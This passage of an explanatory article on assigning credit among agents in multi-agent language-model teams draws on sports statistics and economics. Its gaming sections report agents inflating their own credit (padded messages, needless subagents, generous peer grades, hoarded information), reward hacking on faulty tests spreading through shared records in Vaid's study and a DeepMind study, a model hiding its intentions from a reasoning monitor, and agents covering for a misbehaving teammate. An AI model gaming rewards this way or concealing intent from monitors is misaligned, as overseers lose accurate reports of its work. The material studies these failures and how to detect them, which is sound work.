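Every part of the fix seemed to help. On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3% with the full method, 47.9% with the division restored, 45.3% without the influence reward and 50.6% without restarts. But ReMA's training reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, so some of the improvement may come from more stable training rather than from an agent contributing more.

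The printed formula for the influence reward gives a negative number to a message that makes the next one more likely, so anyone reusing it should check the sign. A misleading message can also have a large influence, so influence isn't the same as usefulness.

A team can still improve under a shared reward. Li and colleagues used ReMA's shared reward to train their Thinker and Solver, and the MATH500 score rose from 74.4% to 75.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.4% to 78.0% with the Qwen3-4B base model. They didn't measure each agent's influence during training, so one agent may still have accounted for most of the gain.

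Adding agents can also bring little benefit without any of them slacking. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied debates among up to 30 copies of a model. The title refers to an old finding that people's individual output falls as their group grows. They calculated how many independent agents would provide as much information as the N agents in the debate:

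effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was already about 0.97 before the agents had read one another's answers, and even very large teams were worth only about 1.2 independent agents. The agents couldn't have been relying on their teammates at that point. They were doing the same work and reaching the same answers.

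Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed agents their own previous answers, or answers to unrelated questions, instead of their teammates' answers. Reconsidering an answer this way raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and real debate differed from self-correction by at most 3 points. Most of the apparent benefit of teammates therefore came from having a second attempt. Mixing models reduced the duplication, but changing how the agents communicated didn't overcome the limit.

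*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports "cognitive loafing" in language models, but its tests present a model with a supposed consensus rather than putting it in a working team. The results are evidence that models can defer to a majority, which is different from leaving work to teammates.

Agents asked to watch each other can end up covering for a free-rider. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put four GPT-5.4 mini agents in a cooking game and secretly instructed one to misbehave in some of the games. One kind of bad teammate promised to do a job and then did something else. In 48.3% of the messages correcting this teammate, the sender changed its own plan, often to cover the missing work. This help keeps the team's score up but makes a free-rider harder to detect from the score.

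Heo and colleagues also told the agents to identify who was causing any breakdown. This instruction helped against the most damaging kind of bad teammate, but teams with no misbehaving agents served 37.5% fewer soups. An outside check on a sample of runs would avoid distracting the agents from their work.

### Swimmers in relays

Relay swimmers also race alone, so researchers can compare their effort in a team with their effort as individuals. Raw times overstate effort in the relay, because every swimmer after the first can time the dive to a teammate's arrival instead of reacting to a signal. *Comparison of Starts and Turns between Individual and Relay Swimming Races* reports that swimmers at the European Junior Championships covered the first 15 metres about 6% faster in relays.

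Researchers dispute the size of the correction for this start. Skorski, Etxebarria and Thompson (2016), in *Breaking the Myth That Relay Swimming Is Faster Than Individual Swimming*, studied 778 races by 166 elite men and added 0.73 seconds to the relay times of the second, third and fourth swimmers. Hüffmeier and Krumm, in *No Myth far and wide*, rejected their conclusion, citing an earlier study in which swimmers in these positions were faster in relays if their team had a good chance of a medal, even after a correction for the start.

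Other findings differ on who tries harder. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swims in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains in Action Teams* and found that effort rose steadily from the first relay position to the last. In *Predicting performance in 4 x 200-m freestyle swimming relay events*, position generally made no significant difference, but a team's slowest swimmer was typically 0.62 seconds faster in the relay than in the individual race. If the ranking used the same individual times, part of that gain could be luck, because a swimmer who had an unusually bad individual race would tend to improve in the next one. In *Social Comparison, Social Indispensability, or Both?*, Torka, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2024) also report that the weakest members usually gain most, but say the reason is unclear.

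This is consistent with Holmstrom, because officials time every leg of a relay and everyone can see who swam slowly. Comparing solo and team performance and correcting for the start are also useful for AI agents, although we can't infer how language models behave from the swimmers' motives. A coding agent that receives a good plan has a head start over the same agent working alone, so a fair solo test should give it the same plan.

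### Testing a suspected free-rider

The simplest test for free-riding is to replace the suspected agent with a weak stand-in, such as a much smaller model or a program that always returns the same neutral message. If the team does just as well, the agent is contributing little. But a small test can easily miss a useful agent. Even if 100 runs of each version show no clear difference, the agent may still be contributing 5 or 10 points.

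Another test is whether later agents respond to the suspected agent's messages. An engineer with access to the model can block attention to a message, as Zhang and colleagues did. An engineer without that access can re-run the later agents several times with the original message and several times with neutral text of the same length. If the results don't differ, reading the message can help show whether its author is to blame, since a reviewer may have found a real bug that the coder ignored.

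The engineer should then have the suspected free-rider do the same job alone, with the same inputs. An agent that does the job well alone but sends empty messages in the team has the ability and isn't using it. To find out why, the engineer can continue training one copy without the length penalty and another with a stronger individual signal, and see which one starts contributing again.

An agent may also have little to do because its teammates are good. Suppose 98% of the coder's drafts are correct and the reviewer fixes all the others. The reviewer changes the result in only 2% of runs, so it could look idle in a short log. The engineer can plant faults in some drafts to see whether the reviewer catches them. Two agents that can replace each other may both have zero leave-one-out credit, so the engineer can test a backup search agent by switching off the main one.

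| Result of the tests | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good work alone, empty or copied messages in the team | Free-riding learned in training | Check the length penalty and the training signal |
| Poor work both alone and in the team | Lack of ability | Change the model or its instructions |
| Useful messages that later agents ignore | A faulty hand-over | Change what the later agents read or how they use it |
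| Good work that repeats a teammate's | Redundancy | Remove one agent, or keep it as a backup |
| Few changes in ordinary runs, but it catches planted faults | A useful standby | Keep it if the failures it prevents cost more than running it |

A standby agent can lose its skill if the team keeps training on tasks where it is rarely needed, because those runs give it almost no training signal. Including some runs with planted faults, or with the main agent switched off, gives it something to learn from.

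## Gaming of individual credit scores

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution reduces the incentive to free-ride, but it also lets an agent raise its own score in ways that do nothing for the team, or even harm it. Professional basketball had a small, well-documented example of this until 2025.

### Shots at the end of a quarter

A basketball player far from the basket can still take a shot with a second or two left in a quarter. Players have made 239 of 6,413 attempts from beyond half-court since 2013–14, or 3.7%, according to DNVR, a Denver sports site. Each made shot scores three points, so an attempt is worth about 0.11 points to the team on average, and the team risks almost nothing because the quarter is about to end.

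But a miss used to count against the shooter. If a player has made 160 of 400 three-point shots, one more miss lowers the success rate from 40.0% to 39.9%, and many players have bonuses tied to such statistics. NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt* describes how players responded by hesitating until the buzzer had sounded, so the shot didn't count.

For the 2025–26 season, the league's owners decided to charge these misses to the team instead of the player, who still gets credit for a shot that goes in. According to Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages*, the rule covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in the team's own half.

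Through November of that season, players attempted 294 such shots, compared with 151 in the same period a year earlier. An earlier trial in the G League, the NBA's development league, had raised attempts by 44%. Other things may have changed between the seasons, but no other change seems likely to have nearly doubled attempts. The benefit to the teams was tiny. Players made seven of these shots instead of three, which added 12 points across the whole league.

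DNVR quotes the commentator Zach Lowe, who disliked the rule because, until then, refusing to shoot had shown which players cared more about their statistics than about winning.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

A larger distortion in basketball concerns players who make their teammates better. *Productivity Spillovers in Team Production* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Price, 2015) used 905,378 possessions from four NBA seasons to rate each player separately on scoring, defending and helping teammates to score. Adjusted plus-minus combines a player's own scoring and help for teammates in a single number. The paper could separate them because it also used the record of who scored.

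The table shows what an improvement of one standard deviation in each skill was worth to a team, and how much more players with that skill earned.

| Skill | Gain in points margin per 100 possessions | Higher earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 2.7 | 46% |
| Defending | 2.1 | 18% |
| Helping teammates to score | 1.7 | 10% |

Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that teams undervalue helping more than fivefold, because scoring adds 1.6 times as much as helping to team success but 8.7 times as much to income. The earnings figures in the table give a ratio of 4.6 instead of 8.7, which would make helping undervalued about threefold. Some of this apparent undervaluation may be an artefact, because the ratings for helping were less consistent from season to season than those for scoring, and noise in a rating makes its link with pay look weaker.

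The study shows that players had an incentive to pass the ball less, but it measured only pay, so it doesn't show that anyone acted on that incentive. When LeBron James became a free agent in 2010, the model predicted that choosing Miami over Cleveland would lower his chance of scoring on a possession from 18.7% to 16.5%, while greatly improving Miami's results. A credit score based on his own points would have fallen with the move.

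Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argued that when a worker has several tasks and only one affects pay, paying more for that task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can therefore be the best choice even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

Suppose the software team's reviewer has a limited number of tokens. It spends a share x of them on finding faults and the rest on explaining how to fix them. Both are necessary, so the review raises the pass rate by 0.2x(1 − x), which is highest, at 5 percentage points, when x is 1/2. If the reviewer gets the team's reward plus a bonus of w for finding faults, it maximises

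0.2x(1 − x) + wx,

which gives x = 1/2 + 2.5w, up to a maximum of 1. With w = 0.1, the reviewer spends three-quarters of its tokens on finding faults, and the gain in the pass rate falls to 3.75 points. With w = 0.2, it explains nothing and the gain disappears.

The bonus does this damage even though it measures fault-finding perfectly, so a more accurate measurement wouldn't help. The designer could reduce the bonus, reward explanations too, or give the two tasks to separate agents.

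### Forms of gaming in AI teams

In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang lists several ways agents can exploit their rewards during training. The table includes these and two others that follow from how credit rules work.

| Form | How it raises credit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless subagents | The orchestrator earns a reward for running subagents in parallel | Kimi's reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent it |
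| Padded messages | A grader scores each message, and longer ones collect more partial credit | Zhang reports it in debate systems |
| Redundant tool calls | Every successful call earns a reward | Some training methods tie the reward to the task's result to prevent it |
| Generous grades | Agents grade each other, or the grader is closely related to the agents | Zhang reports agents and graders drifting together until the grades carry no information |
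| Claiming others' work | The grader credits whoever states a result, not whoever found it | Not among Zhang's cases |
| Withholding help | Credit depends on doing better than teammates | Not among Zhang's cases |

Some of the evidence for needless subagents and redundant calls is indirect. It comes from countermeasures, which show that designers expected the problem but not how often it occurs.

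Changing the rule for peer grades may only change how agents game them. If each agent's reward is the average grade from its teammates, three agents that always give one another full marks all get the maximum. If the grades must add up to a fixed total, agents no longer gain by all grading generously, but an agent can gain by marking a teammate down. SEPO limits the damage by giving agents' ratings only a small influence on the reward.

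Relative credit also discourages agents from helping each other. Suppose an agent's credit is its own grade minus the average grade of its three-agent team. If its help raises a teammate's grade by 0.3, the average rises by 0.1 and the helper loses 0.1 of credit, even if the team now passes more tasks.

Leave-one-out credit can encourage agents to hoard information if the test removes an agent partway through a run. Suppose a team passes 70% of its tasks with a search agent and 50% if that agent never takes part. If the agent writes its findings in a shared file, removing it halfway might lower the pass rate only to 68%, for a credit of 2 points. If it shares its findings only when asked, removing it halfway might lower the pass rate to 50%, for a credit of 20 points. Removing the agent from the start gives 20 points in both cases, so it doesn't reward the agent for withholding its findings.

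### Three credit rules with the same weak grader

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, compared how different credit rules affect gaming. Park trained teams of three agents to write short programs. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its own trainable additions. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the conversation and the program and gave a reward between 0 and 1. It had no access to the real tests, which Park ran separately without using the results in training.

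The grader tended to score programs too high. Across all the final evaluations, it gave a failing program at least 0.5 on 40.5% of tasks, and a correct program less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. A team could therefore increase its reward without solving more tasks.

Park tried three ways of turning the grader's judgment into rewards. Under the shared reward, every agent received the team's score. With individual grades, the grader also scored each agent's contribution. Counterfactual credit, based on COMA, was the team's score minus the score the team got after the experimenter resampled one agent's contribution and kept the others fixed.

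The table shows results on 50 new tasks after 240 training steps, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the grader's reward minus the true pass rate, with its standard error.

| Credit rule | True pass rate | Grader's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
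| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Park had expected individual grades to widen the gap, since each agent would have its own score to exploit, but in the final results the gap was the same as with the shared reward. With counterfactual credit, the gap was 0.22 smaller than with the shared reward. This difference is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Counterfactual credit may also have produced better programs than the shared reward, but the evidence for this is weaker, at about 1.5 standard errors.

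Park's explanation is that an agent's real effect is harder to game than a grade. But the counterfactual credit measured an agent's effect on the grader's score, not on test results, so an agent that raised the score without improving the program would still have earned credit.

Some of the smaller gap may instead come from weaker or even reversed pressure to raise the grader's score. As Park describes the training formula, it multiplies an agent's credit by the team's advantage, and both can be negative. If a message lowered the grader's score by 0.2 in a run with an advantage of −1, the product is +0.2, so training makes that message more likely. Testing a shared reward with a lower learning rate would help distinguish this effect from a real benefit of counterfactual credit.

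Park also replaced one trained agent with the untrained model, and the grader's reward for the three-agent teams changed by at most 0.03. Park interprets this as evidence of little free-riding, but the reward would also change little if the replaced agent had been free-riding.

The study tested one pair of small models on one kind of task, and its counterfactual rule required an extra grading for every agent in every run. Its results are a good reason to test credit rules for gaming before using them, but they are not enough to predict how large the gap would be in another team.

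### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what its teammates have done, which challenges the assumption behind individual credit that each agent's behaviour is its own. The study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

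When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

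Suppose agent A cheats and agent B copies it. The log shows that B broke a rule, but B would probably have behaved well alone, and replacing it with another copy of the same model would change nothing. Blaming A has a similar problem, because another agent might have cheated without A. In the first round of one experiment, before agents had any teammates' work to copy, 33% of them cheated. If their choices were independent, removing A from a team of four would still leave about a 70% chance that at least one of the other three would cheat in that round.

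Vaid traced much of that first-round cheating to a sentence in the team's instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone with this sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without it. Correcting the test and the sentence would therefore do more to reduce cheating than replacing either agent.

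The choice of model still matters. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a faulty test accepted a cheat, and it reported the test every time. Credit based on the visible tests would have ranked Claude Opus 5.5 below the agents that cheated.

These rates don't apply directly to ordinary teams, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave agents no honest way to pass. But cheating can start and spread without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a DeepMind study of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure, while others objected.

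### Defences and their costs

The main defences differ in cost and in the kinds of gaming they leave possible.

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward an agent's marginal effect on a verified outcome | Extra runs, and reliable tests that agents can't see | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Keep diagnostic scores out of training | Less detailed feedback for the agents | Gaming of the reward that remains |
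| Phase out auxiliary rewards | Choosing when and how fast to reduce them | Flaws in the final reward |
| Audit runs at random | A careful check of each selected run | Rare gaming, and gaming the auditor misses |

Rewarding agents for their marginal effect on a verified outcome counters the most forms of gaming. A padded message or an unnecessary tool call earns nothing if the hidden tests give the same result without it. But each comparison takes extra runs, and a single comparison is very noisy. Someone must also be able to verify the outcome, which is easier for a program than for a strategy report. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, a related precaution that takes less computation.

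Keeping diagnostic scores out of training requires no extra runs. For instance, a score for how useful a reviewer's comments are can help an engineer find problems as long as the reviewer gains nothing by raising it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers added a monitor of a model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so the monitor became less useful.

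Choosing between trained versions by a diagnostic score also somewhat favors versions whose scores are inflated by luck or gaming. If half the variation in the score between versions comes from luck or gaming, then on average half of the winning version's lead does too. Retesting the winner with a different measure gives a fairer estimate.

Phasing out auxiliary rewards, as Kimi did with those for delegation, takes little computation, but the timing is difficult. If the rewards end too early, the orchestrator may not have learned to delegate, and if they last too long, it may learn to create useless work. Zhang found no principled method for choosing the schedule, and Kimi hasn't published the schedule it used.

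Random audits are most useful for discovering that gaming exists. If agents game 5% of runs and an auditor always recognises it, checking 60 random runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. In Park's experiment, a simple classifier based on the words in the conversation distinguished runs with large gaps from runs with small ones 67% to 74% of the time, so a similar one could help choose further runs to check.

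Using audits to punish gaming is harder. Suppose gaming adds 0.1 to an agent's reward and auditors check 5% of runs. To deter gaming, the penalty must exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is twice the reward for a pass. If an agent games every run, these rare, large penalties add about 0.19 to the variance of its reward, about the same as the variance in pass/fail results for a team that passes 75% of its tasks. The penalties may also teach the agent to avoid detection instead of gaming less, as happened with the monitored model. It is usually better to use audit findings to correct the score or the instructions.

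In a team with a shared record, an audit should also address cheats that other agents have seen and may copy. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the system's acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked better before the system had accepted anything. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 cheated after two such warnings. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better still, but Vaid didn't test that.

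## Checking a credit assignment before acting on it

The credit assigned to each agent can be wrong even when no agent is gaming the method, and the errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the true contributions. An engineer can still test the method on agents with a known effect, check whether its results repeat, use it to predict how new line-ups will perform, and finally try the changes to agents that it recommends. Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a method that fails an early one doesn't need the later ones.

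### Planting agents with a known effect

The easiest known effect to plant as a test is zero. An engineer can add an agent that only rewords a teammate's message, or replace a model with an identical copy, and check that the estimated credit is close to zero. With 20 idle agents, about one of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. If five do, the intervals are too narrow.

A harmful agent added to test a credit assignment should do damage of a known size. Suppose the software team passes 60% of its tasks, and the engineer adds a formatter that breaks a quarter of all programs at random. The formatter's true effect is −15 percentage points, a quarter of the 60%. It has to run after the reviewer, because the reviewer might otherwise repair some of the damage and make the true effect unknown.

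| Planted agent | Correct result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a teammate's message | Credit near zero | It takes credit from the teammate |
| Breaks a quarter of programs | About −15 points | Credit near zero or positive |
| Exact copy of the coder | Almost no leave-one-out credit for either coder, equal Shapley values | One copy gets most of the credit |

An agent that only repeats what automated checks have already found can score well on a simple count of faults. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) tested ways of scoring agents that look for faults in a bank's credit model. Automated checks found three of the five planted faults. One scripted agent, the "parrot", repeated only those three and scored three out of five on a simple count. When only the faults missed by the automated checks counted,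 it scored zero out of two. Adding another automated check raised the parrot's simple count to four out of five, although the parrot hadn't changed. The agents were scripts, so the results test the scoring and not any real agent.

Earlier versions of the same test software contained nine faults between them, yet passed all their own checks. In one version, the comparison never ran the program being tested, so it always passed. An engineer should therefore also break the credit method on purpose, for example by shuffling the scores among the runs and confirming that the credit disappears.

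*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* plants false information in each agent's work and checks whether the errors do the most damage when planted in the work of the agents with the most credit. Across four workflows, the average rank correlation between credit and damage was 0.61 for weak errors and 0.87 for medium and strong ones. Damage is only a rough guide to contribution, because an agent that contributes little can still ruin the result if it controls an important step.

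### Splitting the tasks in half

An engineer can test whether a credit assignment is repeatable by randomly splitting the tasks into two halves, calculating credit from each half, and comparing the results. Putting repeated runs of the same tasks in both halves is a weaker test, because the ranking might hold only for those tasks. With three agents, two random rankings are identical one time in six, so the engineer should repeat the split many times.

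Each half has only half the data, so the correlation *r* between the halves understates the reliability of the full estimate, which is roughly 2r / (1 + r). *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a split-half correlation of 0.66, based on ten runs, for a measure of how consistently agents use the same sequence of tools. If that figure is uncorrected, the reliability of all ten runs is about 0.80. Reliability can be far lower, as it was for C3's credit in a ten-agent chain.

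A single pass through the tasks may not show which of two agents is better. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a coding agent using a weak model found the root cause of a fault in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases on three passes. A database agent using the same model ranged from 66% to 71%, so either agent could have scored higher in a single-pass comparison. With a stronger model, the coding agent scored 86.7% to 87.8% and the database agent 81.1% to 85.6%, so the coding agent would have scored higher whichever pass was used.

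### Standards from sports statistics

Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, proposed three tests for sports statistics and applied them to 70 from basketball and 40 from hockey. Discrimination is the share of the variation between players that reflects real differences:

discrimination = 1 − (variance due to chance / total variance between players).

Resampling each team's games and recalculating the statistic gives an estimate of the chance variance. Stability is the share of the variation, once chance is removed, that comes from lasting differences between players rather than changes from season to season. Independence is the share of a statistic's variation that other statistics can't predict.

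| Statistic | Finding |
|---|---|
| Three-point percentage | Over half the variation between players in a season is chance, and it was the least stable basketball statistic |
| Free-throw percentage | Separates players poorly within a season but is very stable |
| Rebounds, blocks and assists | Separate players well and are stable, largely because they reflect position |
| Hockey plus-minus | Separates players poorly because there are few goals |
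| Steals in basketball | The other 69 statistics explain only 60% of the variation |

The same calculation works for agents. Suppose the pass rates of ten coders have a standard deviation of 6 points, and each coder has made 100 runs. At a pass rate of about 60%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so discrimination is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33. With 400 runs each, it would be about 0.67.

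Differences between roles can make a useless measure look good. For example, the number of words an agent writes might reliably separate planners from reviewers without showing which planner is best. Franks and colleagues recommend recalculating the tests within a single position when the decision concerns only that position.

In one analysis, a single underlying factor explained about three-quarters of the variation in five overall basketball ratings, so agreement among such ratings is weak evidence that they are right. Likewise, leave-one-out and Shapley rankings for an AI team are affected by the same lucky results when they are computed from the same runs.

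A statistic can pass all three tests and still be irrelevant. A player's postcode at birth is stable, differs between players and is unrelated to other statistics, but it doesn't indicate the player's value. Franks and colleagues therefore suggest relevance as a fourth test. They also distinguish rewarding a past season, where luck may count, from signing a player, where only repeatable performance matters. The same distinction applies between paying an agent's owner for last month's results and deciding whether to keep the agent.

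### Predicting new line-ups

One way to test relevance is to predict results the method hasn't seen. Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, tested adjusted plus-minus this way. He estimated player ratings from games up to February 2009, then predicted the winning margins of games in March and April from the players on court. He chose the strength of the ridge penalty and other settings using only the earlier games.

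| Method | Typical error in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average home advantage only | 12.58 | 0% |
| Ordinary regression, one season | 12.76 | Less than 0% |
| Ordinary regression, three seasons | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge regression, one season | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge regression, three seasons | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary player ratings were worse than no ratings. Sill writes that ridge regression nearly doubled the accuracy. With three seasons of data, it did nearly double the variation explained, but the typical error fell by only 0.54 points. Ridge regression changed individual ratings much more. With the same season of data, it moved Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd.

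Watts and colleagues tested their pooling of little-used players in a similar way, choosing the settings using only games up to February. Pooling reduced the error by 0.3%, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.013 to 0.070 points. The improvement is probably real, but it is so small that it would rarely change a decision about a player.

To check a credit assignment for an AI team, the engineer should use it to predict the scores of whole line-ups that were left out of the data used to assign credit. If only some runs of each line-up are left out, a method could predict well from each line-up's average score without dividing the credit correctly. The predictions should also be more accurate than those from a simple alternative, such as giving every agent the same credit.

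To test whether their choice of team carried over to new tasks, Jiang and colleagues picked the best team on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured it on the other half, using five random splits. The team they picked most often was the best on the full benchmark in four of five cases, and close to the best in the other. This is encouraging, but they report only the most frequent choice, so readers can't tell how often a split favoured a different team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which measurements from seven benchmarks guide the choice of teams for six others.

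### Changing the recommended agents

If the ranking is useful, changing the top-ranked agents should help more than changing agents picked at random. An improvement alone is weak evidence of this, because many changes help no matter which agent gets them. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, for example, a new prompt had a positive effect for 61% of the combinations of agent, benchmark and team structure.

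In a small team, the engineer can change each agent in turn, and the average gain shows what choosing an agent at random would achieve on average. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs, so testing a random sample of pairs is more practical. The test needs new tasks, since the top-ranked agent probably had some luck on the old ones. It also needs more than one team, because a random guess would pick the best of three agents a third of the time.

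### An audit of the planner, coder and reviewer

Suppose an engineer can afford a stronger model for one agent in the software team. An agent's credit is the change in the team's pass rate when that agent gets the stronger model. The original team and three upgraded teams each try the same 200 tasks once. The numbers are invented.

| Upgraded agent | Tasks passed | Gain in points | 95% interval |
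|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | – | – |
| Planner | 134 | 7.0 | −0.1 to 14.1 |
| Coder | 138 | 9.0 | 1.6 to 16.4 |
| Reviewer | 122 | 1.0 | −4.4 to 6.4 |

The engineer first checks the method with two planted changes whose true effects are known. Replacing the reviewer's model with itself gives an estimate of −1.0 point (−6.9 to 4.9), and adding the harmful formatter gives −14.0 (−21.1 to −6.9). Each interval includes the true effect, which is 0 for the first change and −15 for the second.

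The ranking fails the next check, which is whether it stays the same when the tasks are split randomly into two halves. In one half of one such split, the gains are 9 points for the planner, 7 for the coder and −1 for the reviewer. In the other half, they are 5, 11 and 3. In about half of all random splits, the two halves rank the planner and coder in opposite orders.

The interval on the difference between two agents explains why. Thirty tasks pass only with the upgraded coder and 26 only with the upgraded planner, so the difference is 4/200, or 2 points. Its standard error is

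√(30 + 26 − 4²/200) / 200 = 3.7 points.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coder − planner | 2.0 | −5.3 to 9.3 |
| Coder − reviewer | 8.0 | 0.2 to 15.8 |
| Planner − reviewer | 6.0 | −2.0 to 14.0 |

Comparing the intervals for individual agents can suggest a difference that may not exist or obscure one that the data support. The coder's interval excludes zero and the planner's doesn't, but the two upgrades could easily be equally good. The interval on the difference between the coder and the reviewer excludes zero, even though their individual intervals overlap. Ranks are even less informative, because they show the same one-place gap between coder and planner as between planner and reviewer.

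The engineer then runs all eight combinations of upgrades on 200 new tasks. The engineer predicts the results for combinations with more than one upgrade by adding up the individual gains from the old tasks.

| Upgraded agents | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | 16 | 13 |
| Planner and reviewer | 8 | 8 |
| Coder and reviewer | 10 | 7 |
| All three | 17 | 14 |

The typical error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 if every upgrade is assumed to be worth the same 5.7 points. Four line-ups are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that difference.

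On the new tasks, upgrading only the planner adds 8 points, upgrading only the coder adds 5, and upgrading only the reviewer adds 1. The coder came first in the original ranking, but upgrading it adds hardly more than the 4.7 points expected from upgrading an agent chosen at random. Over all 400 tasks, the gains are 7.5 points for the planner (2.5 to 12.5), 7.0 for the coder (1.8 to 12.2) and 1.0 for the reviewer (−2.8 to 4.8).

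These results justify upgrading the planner or the coder before the reviewer, but they don't show which of the two is more valuable. Detecting a real difference of 2 points between them would take about 5,500 tasks, so price is a better way to choose. The planner writes much less text than the coder and is cheaper to upgrade, so the engineer chooses the planner. The results don't justify dropping the reviewer, because every team had one.

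### How long a score stays valid

Upgrading the planner makes the credit scores outdated, because the coder and reviewer now work with a different planner. The eight combinations tested in this audit already include the team with the upgraded planner. Adding the coder's upgrade to the planner's raises the gain from 8 to 13 points, while adding the reviewer's leaves it at 8. Without those runs, the engineer would have to measure both upgrades again.

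An agent's credit can change when a teammate changes, even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose a reviewer repairs a quarter of the programs that would otherwise fail. If the coder's drafts pass 60% of the time, the reviewer adds 10 percentage points to the team's pass rate. If a better coder's drafts pass 90% of the time, the same reviewer adds only 2.5 points.

Changing how agents share information can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), models of different sizes proposed strategies and voted on which to use. Adding a shared memory consistently lowered the Shapley value of the largest model and generally raised those of the smaller models.

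After changing an agent's model or prompt, the engineer should measure that agent again, along with any agents that exchange work with it. A new tool, router or type of task can affect every agent. The team's overall pass rate can hide these changes, because a better coder can offset a worse reviewer. Jiang and colleagues expect new models to change the team rankings they report, but think their findings about which roles matter most may last longer.

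Old runs can be useful if they are given less weight. Jacobs notes that pooling basketball seasons assumes players stay about equally good, which is false for those who improve or decline quickly. With ridge regression, Sill got the best predictions by giving the previous season a quarter of the current season's weight, and the season before that a sixteenth. Including the older seasons reduced the error by only 0.07 points. There is no reason to expect the same weights to suit AI agents, but an engineer can likewise choose weights by testing which ones best predict recent runs.

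### What a report of agent credit should state

Some omissions can change the result. Stanford's course notes *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* say that ridge ratings depend heavily on the penalty, so anyone who publishes them must state it. Ahmadi Achachlouei counts invalid outputs as misses because, in one example, excluding a single invalid output would reduce an agent's miss rate from 50% to zero.

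The checklist uses the software team's audit as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Which agent should get the stronger model, with the dates of the runs |
| Agents | Exact versions of every model, prompt and tool |
| Comparison and sign | Same agent with the stronger model; positive means the upgrade helps |
| Team score | Share of tasks passing hidden tests; crashed or missing runs count as failures |
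| Runs | 400 tasks, one run per line-up on each task |
| How line-ups were assigned | Every line-up within a batch tried the same tasks |
| Method and settings | Difference in pass rates on the same tasks; no penalty or prior |
| Credit with intervals | Planner 7.5 points (2.5 to 12.5), and likewise for the others |
| Differences with intervals | Planner − coder: 0.5 points (−4.7 to 5.7) |
| Planted agents | True effects 0 and −15; estimates −1 and −14 |
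| Repeatability | Planner and coder change order in about half of splits of the first 200 tasks |
| Prediction | Typical error 2.6 points, or 3.2 with equal credit |
| Action | Top-ranked upgrade gained 5 points; a random choice would average 4.7 |
| Incentives | No agent received a reward based on its credit score |
| Decision supported | Upgrade the planner; no conclusion about dropping the reviewer |
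| When to measure again | After any change to a model, prompt, tool, router or type of task |
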